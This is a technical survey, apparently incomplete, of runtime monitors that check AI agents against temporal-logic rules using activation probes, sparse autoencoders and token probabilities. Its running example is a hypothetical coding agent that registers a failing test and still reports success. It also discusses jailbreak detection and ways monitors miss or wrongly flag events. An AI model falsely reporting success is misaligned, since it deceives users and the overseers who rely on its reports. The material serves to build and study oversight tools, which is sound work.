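# Runtime monitoring of AI systems' internal features against behavioural specifications

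## Signals, events and specifications: the parts of a monitor

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another system's behaviour against a stated rule while that system runs. Engineers have long used them on spacecraft software and operating systems. Researchers now also build them for AI systems, mainly large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of these monitors examine only the model's text and actions. Others also read quantities from inside the network, turn them into named events such as "reports success", and check whether the events occur in a permitted order. The second kind draws on two fields with different vocabularies, the study of what happens inside neural networks and runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running programs.

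### What a monitor can read from a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs.

The model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce the probabilities. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the vector's usual length as 3,000 to 8,000 numbers in models with seven or eight billion parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into one score per vocabulary entry, then uses a standard formula to turn the scores into probabilities.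 A signal is any low-level quantity that a monitor reads during this process, such as an activation or a token probability.

Text can also serve as a signal. Many models write out their working before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model requests an action, such as running a command, then the software executes it and returns the result, and the model continues. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, describe agents that alternate written reasoning with tool calls for tens to hundreds of steps per task. Such a run produces a log of tool calls, a body of text and a very large number of activations.

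Activations are the hardest of these to interpret. Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GateWatch* that a single number in an activation rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers therefore use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant called the bias.

Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation has only three numbers, (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), and that training has given a probe for "a test has failed" the weights (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and the bias −2.0. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives the dot product:

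1.5 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−1.2) + 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.8

Adding the bias gives a score of 0.8. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, here about 0.69. The probe outputs "yes, a test has failed" if the engineer has set the threshold at 0.5, but "no" if the threshold is 0.9.

Unlike a probe, which begins with a label that a person chose, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a much longer vector, in which only a few entries are active, and then to rebuild the original activation from those few. Each entry of the longer vector is a feature, and many features each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a language, a topic or a tone. After training, people work out what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it. A feature "fires" when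 its value exceeds a threshold.

Spanioli and David add that not every feature has a clear interpretation and that an SAE usually works only for the layer it was trained on. A more important limit for monitoring is that training an SAE does not guarantee a feature for the particular concept a safety rule mentions. Rozenfeld and colleagues give this as one reason to train detectors on chosen concepts instead.

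### Runtime verification in ordinary software

Runtime verification developed as a field around a workshop founded in 2001. Leucker (2013) defines its central object, the monitor, as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict.

*Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) defines the terms that most later work uses. An event is an observation about the system, in the simple case a name for something that can happen. The events of interest form the alphabet, and the record of events in one run is the trace. A specification is a text in a formal language that defines which traces are allowed. Instrumentation is added code that detects events in the system and passes them to the monitor in order.

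The Linux kernel documentation's *Monitor wip* page describes a small working case. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can interrupt one task in order to run another, which engineers call preemption. The rule is that the kernel may wake a sleeping task only while preemption is off. Instrumented kernel code emits an event whenever preemption goes off, whenever it comes back on and whenever a wakeup takes place. The monitor is a machine with two states, "preemption on" and "preemption off". Given the trace

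preemption off, wakeup, preemption on, wakeup

it moves to "off", accepts the wakeup, moves back to "on", and then meets a wakeup for which that state has no permitted transition. It reports a violation at the fourth event.

Engineers can trust such a verdict because they can trust the events. For example, the code that switches preemption off also emits the "preemption off" event. Bartocci and colleagues therefore say that a monitor should flag a violation only when the system has violated the property, and that a verdict, once given, should normally stand. Engineers usually generate the monitor automatically from the specification to avoid mistakes in coding it by hand.

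### Events that nobody emits

Developers write a language model's layer arithmetic and training procedure, and training sets the weights. The model performs the same arithmetic whatever the text is about, so no line of code runs specifically when it registers a failing test. An engineer can record every activation, but must then infer such events from the numbers with a probe, an SAE feature or some other method. If the inference is wrong, the monitor checks a trace that does not match the run.

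Ordinary runtime monitoring can also separate the name of an event from the process that detects it. In an example from Bartocci and colleagues, the event temperatureLimit stands for a sensor finding that the temperature has reached 20°C. Sensors make errors, as detectors of internal features do, but an engineer can check a thermometer against a better one. There is no reference instrument of that quality for "the model has registered a failing test". Researchers must construct cases with known answers, for example by planting failures in test runs, and a detector's reliability depends on how well those cases match the ones it meets in use.

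Ferrando's work on runtime verification, *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), treats language models as opaque components, where an observer sees only the outputs and perhaps a few internal signals such as probabilities. A customer who uses a model over the internet is in that position, but a company that runs the model on its own machines can read every activation. Rozenfeld and colleagues give a reason to do so, arguing that paraphrase can hide a harmful request from a filter that examines only text. *Activation Monitoring* compared simple probes with strong text classifiers as detectors of harmful content. It found that the probes were competitive in accuracy and false alarms, and that the two kinds of detector made uncorrelated errors, which is an argument for running both. But these results concern the detection of harmful content, and give little evidence on whether a probe can detect events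 reliably enough to check a rule about their order.

### Two maps: from signals to events, and from events to a verdict

A monitor of this kind computes two functions in sequence. The event mapping takes the signals at each step and returns the set of events that occurred at that step. The rule, written as a specification or an automaton like the kernel's, takes the resulting event trace and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or not yet decided.

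Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, formalises the separation between event mapping and rule for software agents. In the event mapping, a projection selects the fields of each raw record that the monitor may receive, and an abstraction converts them into the monitor's alphabet. The rule is the monitor itself, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a function that moves it to a new state on each observation, and a function that assigns a verdict to the new state. Because the monitor's state keeps track of the past, the abstraction can treat each record separately. Some specification languages have the same division built in. In the Runtime Monitoring Language, used in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), the engineer first defines event types, which are the criteria for counting a raw observation as a given event, and then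 writes the specification using only the names of those types.

People easily confuse the map from signals to events with the map from events to verdict, because a phrase like "rule-based monitor" can describe a system in which only the rule is explicit and a neural network supplies every event. A proof that the automaton correctly implements its formula covers only the step from events to verdict, so the monitor could still derive the wrong events from its signals.

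Either map may be hand-written or learned from data, which makes four combinations:

- **Events and rule both hand-written.** In *AgentLTL* (2026), people write constraints directly over the names and typed arguments of an agent's tools.
- **Learned events, hand-written rule.** GAVEL trains a classifier on activations to detect elements such as "making a threat", and people combine these elements in Boolean rules.
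- **Hand-written events, learned rule.** Cho and colleagues turn each message into a symbol by fixed extraction rules, and an algorithm then builds an automaton from recorded runs.
- **Events and rule both learned.** Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, learn an event alphabet and an automaton from records of runs that succeeded or failed.

Of these four systems, only GAVEL reads activations; the others work from messages and tool records. Their verdicts also differ in meaning. A violation in AgentLTL means that the run broke a rule that a person wrote. An alert from PrefixGuard means that the run resembles earlier runs that failed. PrefixGuard's event labels have no preset meaning, so a person has to compare them with the recorded steps to find out what they track.

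### The running example

Suppose a coding agent edits a program, runs the program's tests and then tells its user how the work went. The rule is that the agent must not report success if it has internally registered a failing test since the last passing test run, or since the start of the task if no run has passed yet. This rule can be stated with three events.

| Event | Meaning | Where the monitor gets it |
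|---|---|---|
| p | a test run passes | the tool log |
| f | the agent internally registers a failing test | internal signals, such as a probe on activations |
| r | the agent reports success | the agent's output |

"Registers" means that the model's internal signals show the pattern that the detector for f was built to recognise. It does not imply belief or awareness.

Event p comes from the tool log because the agent's own account cannot replace the log. Ferrando likewise argues that a model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval. Event r needs some interpretation, since "all done, everything works" and "the fix is in place" could both count, but anyone can check the text.

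The tool log also records failing tests, and in many runs it is enough to detect event f. Reading an internal signal then adds overhead and error without any benefit. In other runs, the log and the internal signal disagree. A test script may catch an error, print it and still exit with the code for success. The log then shows a pass, while the model registers the failure when it processes the printed output. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose monitor sees only tool calls, acknowledges that the monitor cannot see computation inside an opaque script. The log can also show a failure that the model does not register, because the software cut off a long output before the relevant lines reached the model. If the agent then reports success, the report is false but does not break the rule, which covers only failures that the agent registered and passed over.

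In one possible run, the tests pass, the agent makes one more edit, the script swallows an error in the way just described, and the agent registers the failure but reports success anyway. The trace is p, p, f, r, and the verdict at r is "violated". If the agent had fixed the fault and got a clean pass before reporting, the trace would have been p, p, f, p, r, which the rule allows.

Without the detector for f, the violating run is recorded as p, p, r, and so is a harmless run in which the second pass was genuine. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers from its observations if and only if any two runs that produce the same observations also require the same answer. These two runs require different answers, so no rule can tell them apart from those observations. A cautious engineer could have the monitor flag every report of success that follows such a trace, but it would then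 flag the honest reports too.

With the detector back in place, the monitor's verdict depends on the detector's accuracy. Suppose the detector's score falls just short of the threshold when the agent registers the swallowed error. The monitor then receives p, p, r and misses a violation. Or suppose that after a genuine pass the agent opens an old bug report containing the words "test failed", and the detector fires on them. The monitor then receives p, f, r and wrongly flags an honest agent. In both runs the automaton applies the rule correctly to the trace it receives.

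## Writing a specification that can be checked while the model runs

A policy usually begins as a sentence, and people can disagree about how it applies to cases its author never considered. A monitor needs a formula that gives one answer for every event trace and can be evaluated from the steps observed so far. The example here is the coding agent's rule that it must not report success (r) after a registered failure (f) unless a test run has passed (p) in between.

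From here on, each step of a trace is the set of events that occurred at that step, so {p, f} is a step at which both p and f occurred, and {} is a step at which no events occurred.

### Boolean rules and the order of events

The simplest specifications combine statements of the form "this event has occurred in the window" with "and", "or" and "not". The window may be the whole run or only part of it, such as the last twenty steps. Such rules, including GAVEL's, ignore the order of events within the window, which suits policies about content. For example, a threat together with a demand for payment is objectionable whichever comes first.

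The test rule depends on the order of events. The trace {p}, {f}, {r} breaks the rule, while {f}, {p}, {r} is ordinary debugging. Both contain the same three events, so any Boolean rule whose window covers all three steps must give the same result for both. "Alert if f and r have both occurred" flags both traces, and adding "unless p has occurred" flags neither. A two-step window would distinguish these two traces, but then an agent could register a failure, make two more edits and report success without an alert.

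### Past-time logic and the worked example

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for order. Its past-time version looks back from the current step. Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, build it from two temporal operators:

- "Previously φ" holds at a step if φ held at the step immediately before. It is false at the first step.
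- "φ since ψ", in symbols φ S ψ, holds at a step if ψ held at that step or an earlier one, and φ has held at every step after that, up to and including the current one.

The abbreviation "once ψ" stands for true S ψ, which means that ψ has held at some point up to now. The abbreviation "historically φ" means that φ has held at every step so far.

The test rule becomes:

always (r → (¬f S p))

Whenever the agent reports success, a test run must have passed, and the agent must not have registered a failing test since then.

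The monitor can check this without rereading the trace. The condition ¬f S p holds now if p occurs now. It also holds if f does not occur now and the condition already held at the previous step. One stored bit is therefore enough:

S_t = p_t ∨ (¬f_t ∧ S_{t−1}), with S_0 = 0

On the trace {p}, {}, {f}, {r} the monitor computes the following.

| Step | Events | Calculation | Stored bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
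| 1 | {p} | 1 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) | 1 | no report |
| 2 | {} | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 1) | 1 | no report |
| 3 | {f} | 0 ∨ (0 ∧ 1) | 0 | no report |
| 4 | {r} | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) | 0 | violation |

If the agent repairs the fault and gets a new pass before it reports, the trace is {p}, {}, {f}, {p}, {r}. The bit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, so the report is allowed.

The same method works for any past-time formula. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes a construction with one computation node per subformula, in which operators such as "previously" and "since" need only the state at the previous step. The test rule has one such operator, so its monitor stores one bit regardless of the run's length.

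The formula is slightly stricter than the sentence it came from. Because S_0 is 0, an agent that reports success before any test run has passed violates the formula even if it has registered no failure, whereas the sentence permits that report. Setting S_0 to 1 makes the formula match the sentence, as does replacing the condition with "(¬f S p) or historically ¬f". Under the strict formula, an agent that corrects a typo in a project without tests can never report success.

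A second difficulty arises when a pass and a failure occur at the same step. The definition of "since" checks ¬f only at steps after the pass, so the step {p, f} sets the bit to 1. With the script that swallows an error, the monitor therefore treats the failure as already resolved if the event mapping puts the logged pass and the registered failure in one step. The engineer can give the model's reading of the output its own step, as in the earlier trace p, p, f, r. Alternatively, the engineer can change the formula to ¬f S (p ∧ ¬f), which counts only passes without a simultaneous failure. The update then becomes S_t = ¬f_t ∧ (p_t ∨ S_{t−1}).

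### The same monitor as an automaton

The monitor is also an automaton with two states, "clear" when the stored bit is 1 and "blocked" when it is 0.

| Events at the step | Next state from "clear" | Next state from "blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| p, with or without f | clear | clear |
| f without p | blocked | blocked |
| neither p nor f | clear | blocked |

The monitor reports a violation if r occurs at a step that leaves the automaton in "blocked". The automaton starts in "blocked" under the strict formula and in "clear" under the looser reading.

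Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses a Moore machine, an automaton that attaches each output to a state. A Moore machine for this rule needs a third state, "violated", which it never leaves, because no later event can undo a breach of an "always" rule.

A permanent verdict suits an audit but can cause problems when the monitor also blocks actions. Suppose the software blocks the agent's false report, and the agent then repairs the fault, gets a clean pass and reports again. The monitor stays in the "violated" state, so a policy that blocks whenever the monitor is in that state would block the honest report too. Ferrando therefore distinguishes this kind of monitor from a recoverable gate, which checks only whether the current request is permitted given the relevant history. For the test rule, the gate evaluates r → (¬f S p) at the current step and keeps updating the bit after a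 rejection. Ferrando warns against resetting the monitor instead, because a reset can erase history that the rule still depends on. With the looser starting state, a reset would return the automaton to "clear", and the agent could get its false report through by sending it twice.

### Future-time logic

Future-time operators describe the current step and what follows it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) takes "next" and "until" as basic. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that. "Eventually ψ" means "true until ψ", and "always φ" means ¬φ never occurs from now on.

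The page on Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* gives this rule for a task that acquires a resource:

always (ACQUIRE imply ((not KILLED and not CRASHED) until RELEASE))

Once the task acquires the resource, it must release the resource before being killed or crashing. The kernel's monitoring system at first accepted only automata as specifications. Its developers found that automata for complex rules were hard to understand and error-prone, so they added linear temporal logic (LTL) and a tool that generates the automaton from an LTL formula. They also write the operators as words, since people reading the rules may not know LTL.

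The test rule can be put in future-time form as well. A first attempt is always (f → (¬r until p)): after registering a failing test, the agent must not report success until a test run passes. But "until" also requires the pass to happen. An agent that cannot repair the fault, admits it and stops would break this version. The correct formula allows for that case:

always (f → ((¬r until p) ∨ always ¬r))

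It permits exactly the same traces as the past-time rule with S_0 = 1. The past-time version is easier to monitor because the monitor checks it at the moment of the report, when everything needed for the check has already happened.

Future-time logic is more natural for obligations. If d means "the agent discloses the failure to its user", the rule always (f → eventually d) requires the agent to disclose every failing test that it registers. A monitor can do much less with this rule than with the test rule, though the two look equally precise.

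### Verdicts on unfinished runs

A monitor can check only the part of the run that has happened so far, called a prefix. In the three-valued version of LTL that Amjad and colleagues analyse, the verdict on a prefix is "satisfied" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

For an "always" rule such as the test rule, the verdict becomes "violated" at the first forbidden report. Until then it is "undecided", because the next step could still break the rule. For "eventually p", the verdict becomes "satisfied" the first time p holds. It never becomes "violated", however long the monitor waits, because p could still hold later.

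Some formulas never produce a verdict. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb) gives "always eventually ψ" as the standard case, and the disclosure rule behaves the same way. Whatever has happened so far, the agent could still comply by disclosing everything, or break the rule by registering another failure and never mentioning it. The monitor would therefore output "undecided" at every step of every run.

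A prefix is usually called good if it guarantees satisfaction, bad if it guarantees violation, and ugly if no continuation can make it good or bad. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out that an undecided verdict does not imply an ugly prefix. Under "p until q", a run of steps with only p is undecided, but a step with q would satisfy the specification and a step with neither would violate it. An engineer should look for ugly prefixes before deployment, because after one of them the monitor keeps using resources but can never report satisfaction or violation.

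Researchers have defined differently which rules can be monitored. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), an early definition included only some of the rules that a finite prefix can violate, and a later one also included rules that a finite prefix can satisfy. The paper also describes a four-valued scheme that splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". A monitor using this scheme could mark a run with an undisclosed failure as "presumably false". An operator may find this verdict useful, but the next step can reverse it.

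Monitors often compute verdicts for future-time rules by formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, "¬r until p" becomes "true" after a step with p and "false" after a step with r but no p. After a step with neither, the formula is unchanged and the verdict is undecided. Amjad and colleagues discuss two weaknesses of this method. Formulas can grow exponentially in bad cases, although simplifying them at each step usually prevents this. The verdict also comes late if the simplifier fails to reduce a formula that has become trivially true or false. For instance, "next a, or next not a" is true before the run begins, but a simplifier that only tidies up one step at a time doesn't reduce it to "true" until after another step.

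The three-valued definition assumes that the run continues forever, whereas an agent's task ends. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, accordingly judge an agent's plan as a finite trace. A monitor can get the same effect with an event e for "the task ends" and a past-time rule:

always (e → ¬(¬d S f))

The inner part, ¬d S f, holds when the agent has registered a failure and has not disclosed it since. The rule forbids the task from ending while ¬d S f holds, so the monitor can decide at the last step whether the agent broke the rule.

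The other remedy is to add a deadline. "Disclose within five steps" is violated once five steps pass without disclosure. Time limits also make it possible to confirm "always" rules. *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) notes that a time-limited "always" is satisfied only once the last instant of its window has passed, while a time-limited "until" can be satisfied earlier.

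These limits come from the formula alone, and hidden events add others. Bollig describes a system in which an unobservable error always leads to a visible sign, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. A monitor for that system eventually catches every error, but with no upper limit on how long it takes.

### Rules over scores

All of these formulas use yes-or-no events. If the threshold is 0.6, detector scores of 0.61 and 0.99 both become event f. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the difference between the scores. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises STL as extending LTL's operators with time intervals and applying them to continuous-valued signals. STL's basic statements compare a signal with a constant, such as x > 0.6.

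An STL formula has a robustness value as well as a truth value. A positive robustness value means the formula holds, a negative one means it fails, and the size of the value is the margin by which it holds or fails. The value is computed from the robustness values of the formula's parts.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
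| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ, over an interval | the minimum of φ over the interval |
| eventually φ, over an interval | the maximum of φ over the interval |

The definition uses the minimum for "always" because one bad moment breaks such a rule, and the maximum for "eventually" because one good moment is enough.

The same substitutions turn the update for the test rule into arithmetic:

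R_t = max(p_t, min(−f_t, R_{t−1})), with R_0 = −1

Here p_t and r_t are +1 if the event occurs and −1 if it does not, and f_t is the detector's score minus the threshold of 0.6. The rule's value at each step is max(−r_t, R_t), since r → φ means "not r, or φ".

| Step | What happens | Detector score | f_t | R_t | Rule's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a test run passes | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
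| 2 | the agent reads some output | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | the agent reports success | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The "always" operator takes the minimum of the last column, −0.1, so the rule is violated by a narrow margin. The verdict depends on the score of 0.7 at step 2, and a score below 0.6 there would have produced no violation. The margin is in units of the detector's score. It is not the probability that the verdict is wrong, and margins from two detectors may not be comparable.

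During a run, the minimum value for an "always" rule can fall but never rise, so the current value is an upper limit on the final one. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) shows that computing the exact value of an "always" rule with no time limit requires data indefinitely, although a monitor can track certain rules of this type with bounded memory.

### Choosing a language

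The choice of specification language depends mainly on when the monitor must produce a verdict. If the order of events is irrelevant, a Boolean rule is enough, and more people can review it. If the monitor must permit or stop an action at a given moment, past-time LTL fits best because its verdict depends only on past events. Future-time LTL suits obligations if the engineer adds a deadline or an end-of-task event. STL is worth the extra work when the size of a score matters or when the rule concerns seconds instead of steps.

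Past-time rules are also faster to convert into deterministic automata. *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) reports that the conversion takes singly exponential time for pure past-time formulas, but typically doubly exponential time for general LTL. As a rough illustration, 2^5 is 32, while 2^(2^5) is over four billion. The difference matters for long formulas or large combinations of rules, but short rules like the test rule take little time either way.

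*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) restates the known result that no algorithm can decide whether every formula in metric temporal logic, a version of LTL with time bounds, can be satisfied. A tool therefore cannot test every timed rule for contradictions or always reach a verdict at the earliest possible step. The paper instead compiles a monitor directly from the formula's syntax, guarantees that the monitor's verdicts are correct, and separately addresses which violations it catches.

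Many policies also contain numeric time limits. Ferrando's example agent may repair a live system only if someone has approved the repair within the last six monitor steps and the agent has saved a checkpoint within the last three. Checking such a rule takes more than one bit of memory. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) handles a timed "since" by storing the future time points at which the formula might hold and deleting them if the left-hand condition fails in the meantime.

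Such limits count the monitor's own steps, so the event mapping affects what they mean. In Ferrando's system, discarding irrelevant diagnostic events would make an old approval look more recent. The problem is larger for a monitor of internal signals, where a step could be a token, a sentence or a whole tool call. "Within six steps" could then cover less than a second or most of an hour, so a rule about minutes needs timestamps.

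A finite automaton can enforce a fixed limit on a count, such as "at most three failed attempts", by using one state per count. Rules that compare counts without a limit, such as "more passes than failures so far", need more than a finite automaton because the difference can grow indefinitely. No LTL formula over the events can express such a rule either. The engineer can add an integer variable to the monitor, which is easy to program, but the automatic tools for LTL can't then handle the rule.

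To check a limit on a rate, a monitor needs two counts and a rule for when to compare them. Suppose a policy allows at most 5% of an agent's tool calls to fail. One failure in the first ten calls gives a rate of 10%, but after ninety more successful calls the rate is 1%. If the limit applies to the whole run, the monitor has to wait until the run ends. If it applies to the last hundred calls, the monitor can check the rate after every call from the hundredth on, but it must store those hundred results.

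Whatever the language, the engineer can test the finished rule on every short trace. Ferrando did this with an alphabet of six symbols, running a monitor and an independently written evaluator on all 1,554 traces of up to four steps. The two agreed on all 5,910 verdicts. Four steps are too few to reach a limit of six, so Ferrando tested the time limits separately. The test rule has three events and therefore eight possible steps, which gives 4,680 traces of up to four steps, few enough for a computer to check easily. This kind of test shows that two implementations agree about the formula, but it will not reveal a misreading of the policy that both share.

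### Having a language model write the formula

Few people who write policies know temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate policies into it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave fifteen requirements from real software documents to six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They judged all 450 resulting formulas by hand and concluded that general-purpose models perform well enough to assist in a partly automated process. However, fifteen requirements is a small sample.

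Wang and colleagues obtained much worse results on a larger benchmark. GPT-5.2, with twenty worked examples in its prompt, got 48% of its translations wrong. On the LTL part, its error rate was between 50% and 65%, depending on difficulty. After fine-tuning for the task, T5, an older and far smaller model, had an error rate of about 2%. Part of this gap probably reflects the benchmark's own conventions, which a model can learn through fine-tuning but has to guess when it is only prompted. The benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas. An organisation's policies have unwritten conventions too, so GPT-5.2's poor result here may be the better guide for a team that only prompts a general model.

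Valid syntax is a poor sign of correct meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricted the output of small models to grammatical formulas and supplied relevant examples. This raised the share of Mistral-7B's formulas that were valid from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only about 40% of its formulas had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues' systematic review identifies specification as the bottleneck for agent safety. On one benchmark they cite, between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations had the correct meaning, though the translations were into PDDL, a language for planning problems. They rate the certainty of most evidence in the field as very low.

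Errors can also come from linking words to the wrong events. In *GinSign* (2025), two earlier systems arranged the temporal operators correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, but their scores fell to between 39% and 74% when the formula also had to refer to the right events. The paper's own system, designed for this step, scored 93% to 98% on the same three domains. For a monitor of internal signals, the corresponding mistake would be a formula that looks right but checks whether "the output mentions a failing test" when the policy means "the agent registers a failing test".

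Most of this work concerns future-time formulas. Cohen and Peled tested earlier models on past-time LTL and attributed part of the models' difficulty to how rarely it appears in training text. GPT-3.5 translated 10% of their test sentences correctly when given only a description of the operators, and 30% after fine-tuning on 570 examples. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, and even the GPT-5.2 results may understate what current models can do. Still, a good score on future-time rules may not carry over to the past-time rules that monitors often need.

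Automatic checks catch some of the errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses the program Spot to test whether two formulas are equivalent, which is exact but requires a correct formula for comparison. Without one, a team can ask for several translations and see whether they agree. Agreement is weak evidence that a translation is correct. In the STL tests by Wang and colleagues, 37.5% of the translations on which repeated attempts agreed were wrong. They therefore combined agreement with back-translation, in which one model turns the formula back into a sentence and another compares it with the original. Their system then accepts or withholds each formula. When at most 10% of all inputs were allowed to be both accepted and wrong, it accepted about 35% of the STL translations and none of the LTL ones.

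The policy's owner can also help check the specification without learning any logic. When two candidate formulas differ, a program can search for a short trace on which they give different verdicts, and the owner can say which verdict is right. For the test rule, the strict and looser versions disagree on the single step {r}, where the agent reports success though no test has ever run. The owner's verdict on the trace {p, f}, {r} settles whether the agent may report success after a step in which the log shows a pass and the agent registers a failure.

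## Choosing which internal signals to read

To detect event f, in which the coding agent registers a failing test, an engineer can read raw activations, SAE features, token probabilities, or descriptions that a second model writes from the activations. If the agent writes out its reasoning, that reasoning is already text and needs different methods.

These signals require very different amounts of computing resources. The table gives rough counts for the sizes used in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026): a model with about seven billion parameters, activations of 3,584 numbers and an SAE with 32,768 features.

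| Signal | Extra multiplications | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, one probe at one layer | 3,584 per token | one score for a label chosen in advance |
| All SAE features at one layer | about 117 million per token | a list of active features with short descriptions |
| Token probabilities | almost none, since the model computes them anyway | scores for actual words |
| Written description of an activation | about 7 billion per token of the description | sentences |

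The model performs about seven billion multiplications per token, so a full SAE adds less than 2%. If each feature has its own fixed threshold, the monitor can compute only the features it needs, each of which takes one dot product. Writing a 100-token description takes about as much compute as generating 100 tokens of the agent's output, and the description may cover only one activation.

### SAE features against plain probes

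SAE features seem a natural choice for a monitor because an engineer can search their descriptions for "failing test" before collecting any data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether the features also make better detectors.

The researchers compared the probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The plain probes were five standard types of classifier, trained on the activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a simple classifier on those features. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

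The comparison simulated an engineer who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, this engineer would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have dropped slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were few, positives were rare or some labels were wrong. Plain logistic regression did better than SAE probes on eight test sets that differed from the training data, for example through translation.

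In one of these failures, a feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A "failing test" feature found on the output of one testing tool could likewise miss failures reported by another. The descriptions can also be wrong. A feature that detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an engineer searching for Italy would have missed it.

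An earlier study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues identified a possible reason. When they took each feature's highest value over the whole text, SAE probes beat plain last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. They then let the plain probes use the whole text too, through attention pooling. An attention-pooled probe learns one vector that sets each token's weight and another that sets its score, then outputs the weighted average of the scores. SAE probes beat these attention-pooled probes on 8.7% of tasks.

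Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found much the same on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, SAEs underperformed at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training prompts.

Later work has mostly added to the doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or firing patterns were fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 as inputs to probes, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained ones. In an artificial test with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction and a readable description are therefore weak evidence that a feature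 tracks anything the model uses.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that a future form of SAE may be more useful for monitoring. For now, a plain probe is the better default for event f. SAE features are still useful for inspecting the detector's training data. In a dataset of human and AI writing, one feature separated the two fairly well but fired mainly on punctuation, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They could get the same clue from a plain probe, but only by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

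### Token probabilities

A monitor can read the scores behind the token probabilities without any training. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used them to study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. At each token t they computed

S_t = (mean score of compliance words) − (mean score of refusal words)

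using the ten highest-scoring words from each of two fixed lists. S_t is negative when refusal words have the higher scores.

Across 720 responses from four models, the average of S_t over the first five tokens separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.771. A classifier trained on 13 properties of the sequence reached 0.826. Stopping generation early based on S_t cut the overall success rate of the attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plain harmless questions. But it had no effect on any of the four models when the attack was spread over several turns. Park and colleagues also compared S_t with a direction for refusal in the models' activations. The two agreed in 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack, and the results for one model showed the limits of a fixed word list.

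The method needs the score of every listed word, so it does not work through a service that returns only the few most likely tokens. It is also poorly suited to detecting event f, because the margin between "failed" and "passed" mostly reflects which word the model is about to write. An agent that registers a failure but is about to report success may well give "passed" the higher score. Token probabilities are more useful for detecting r, the report itself.

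### Decoders that put activations into words

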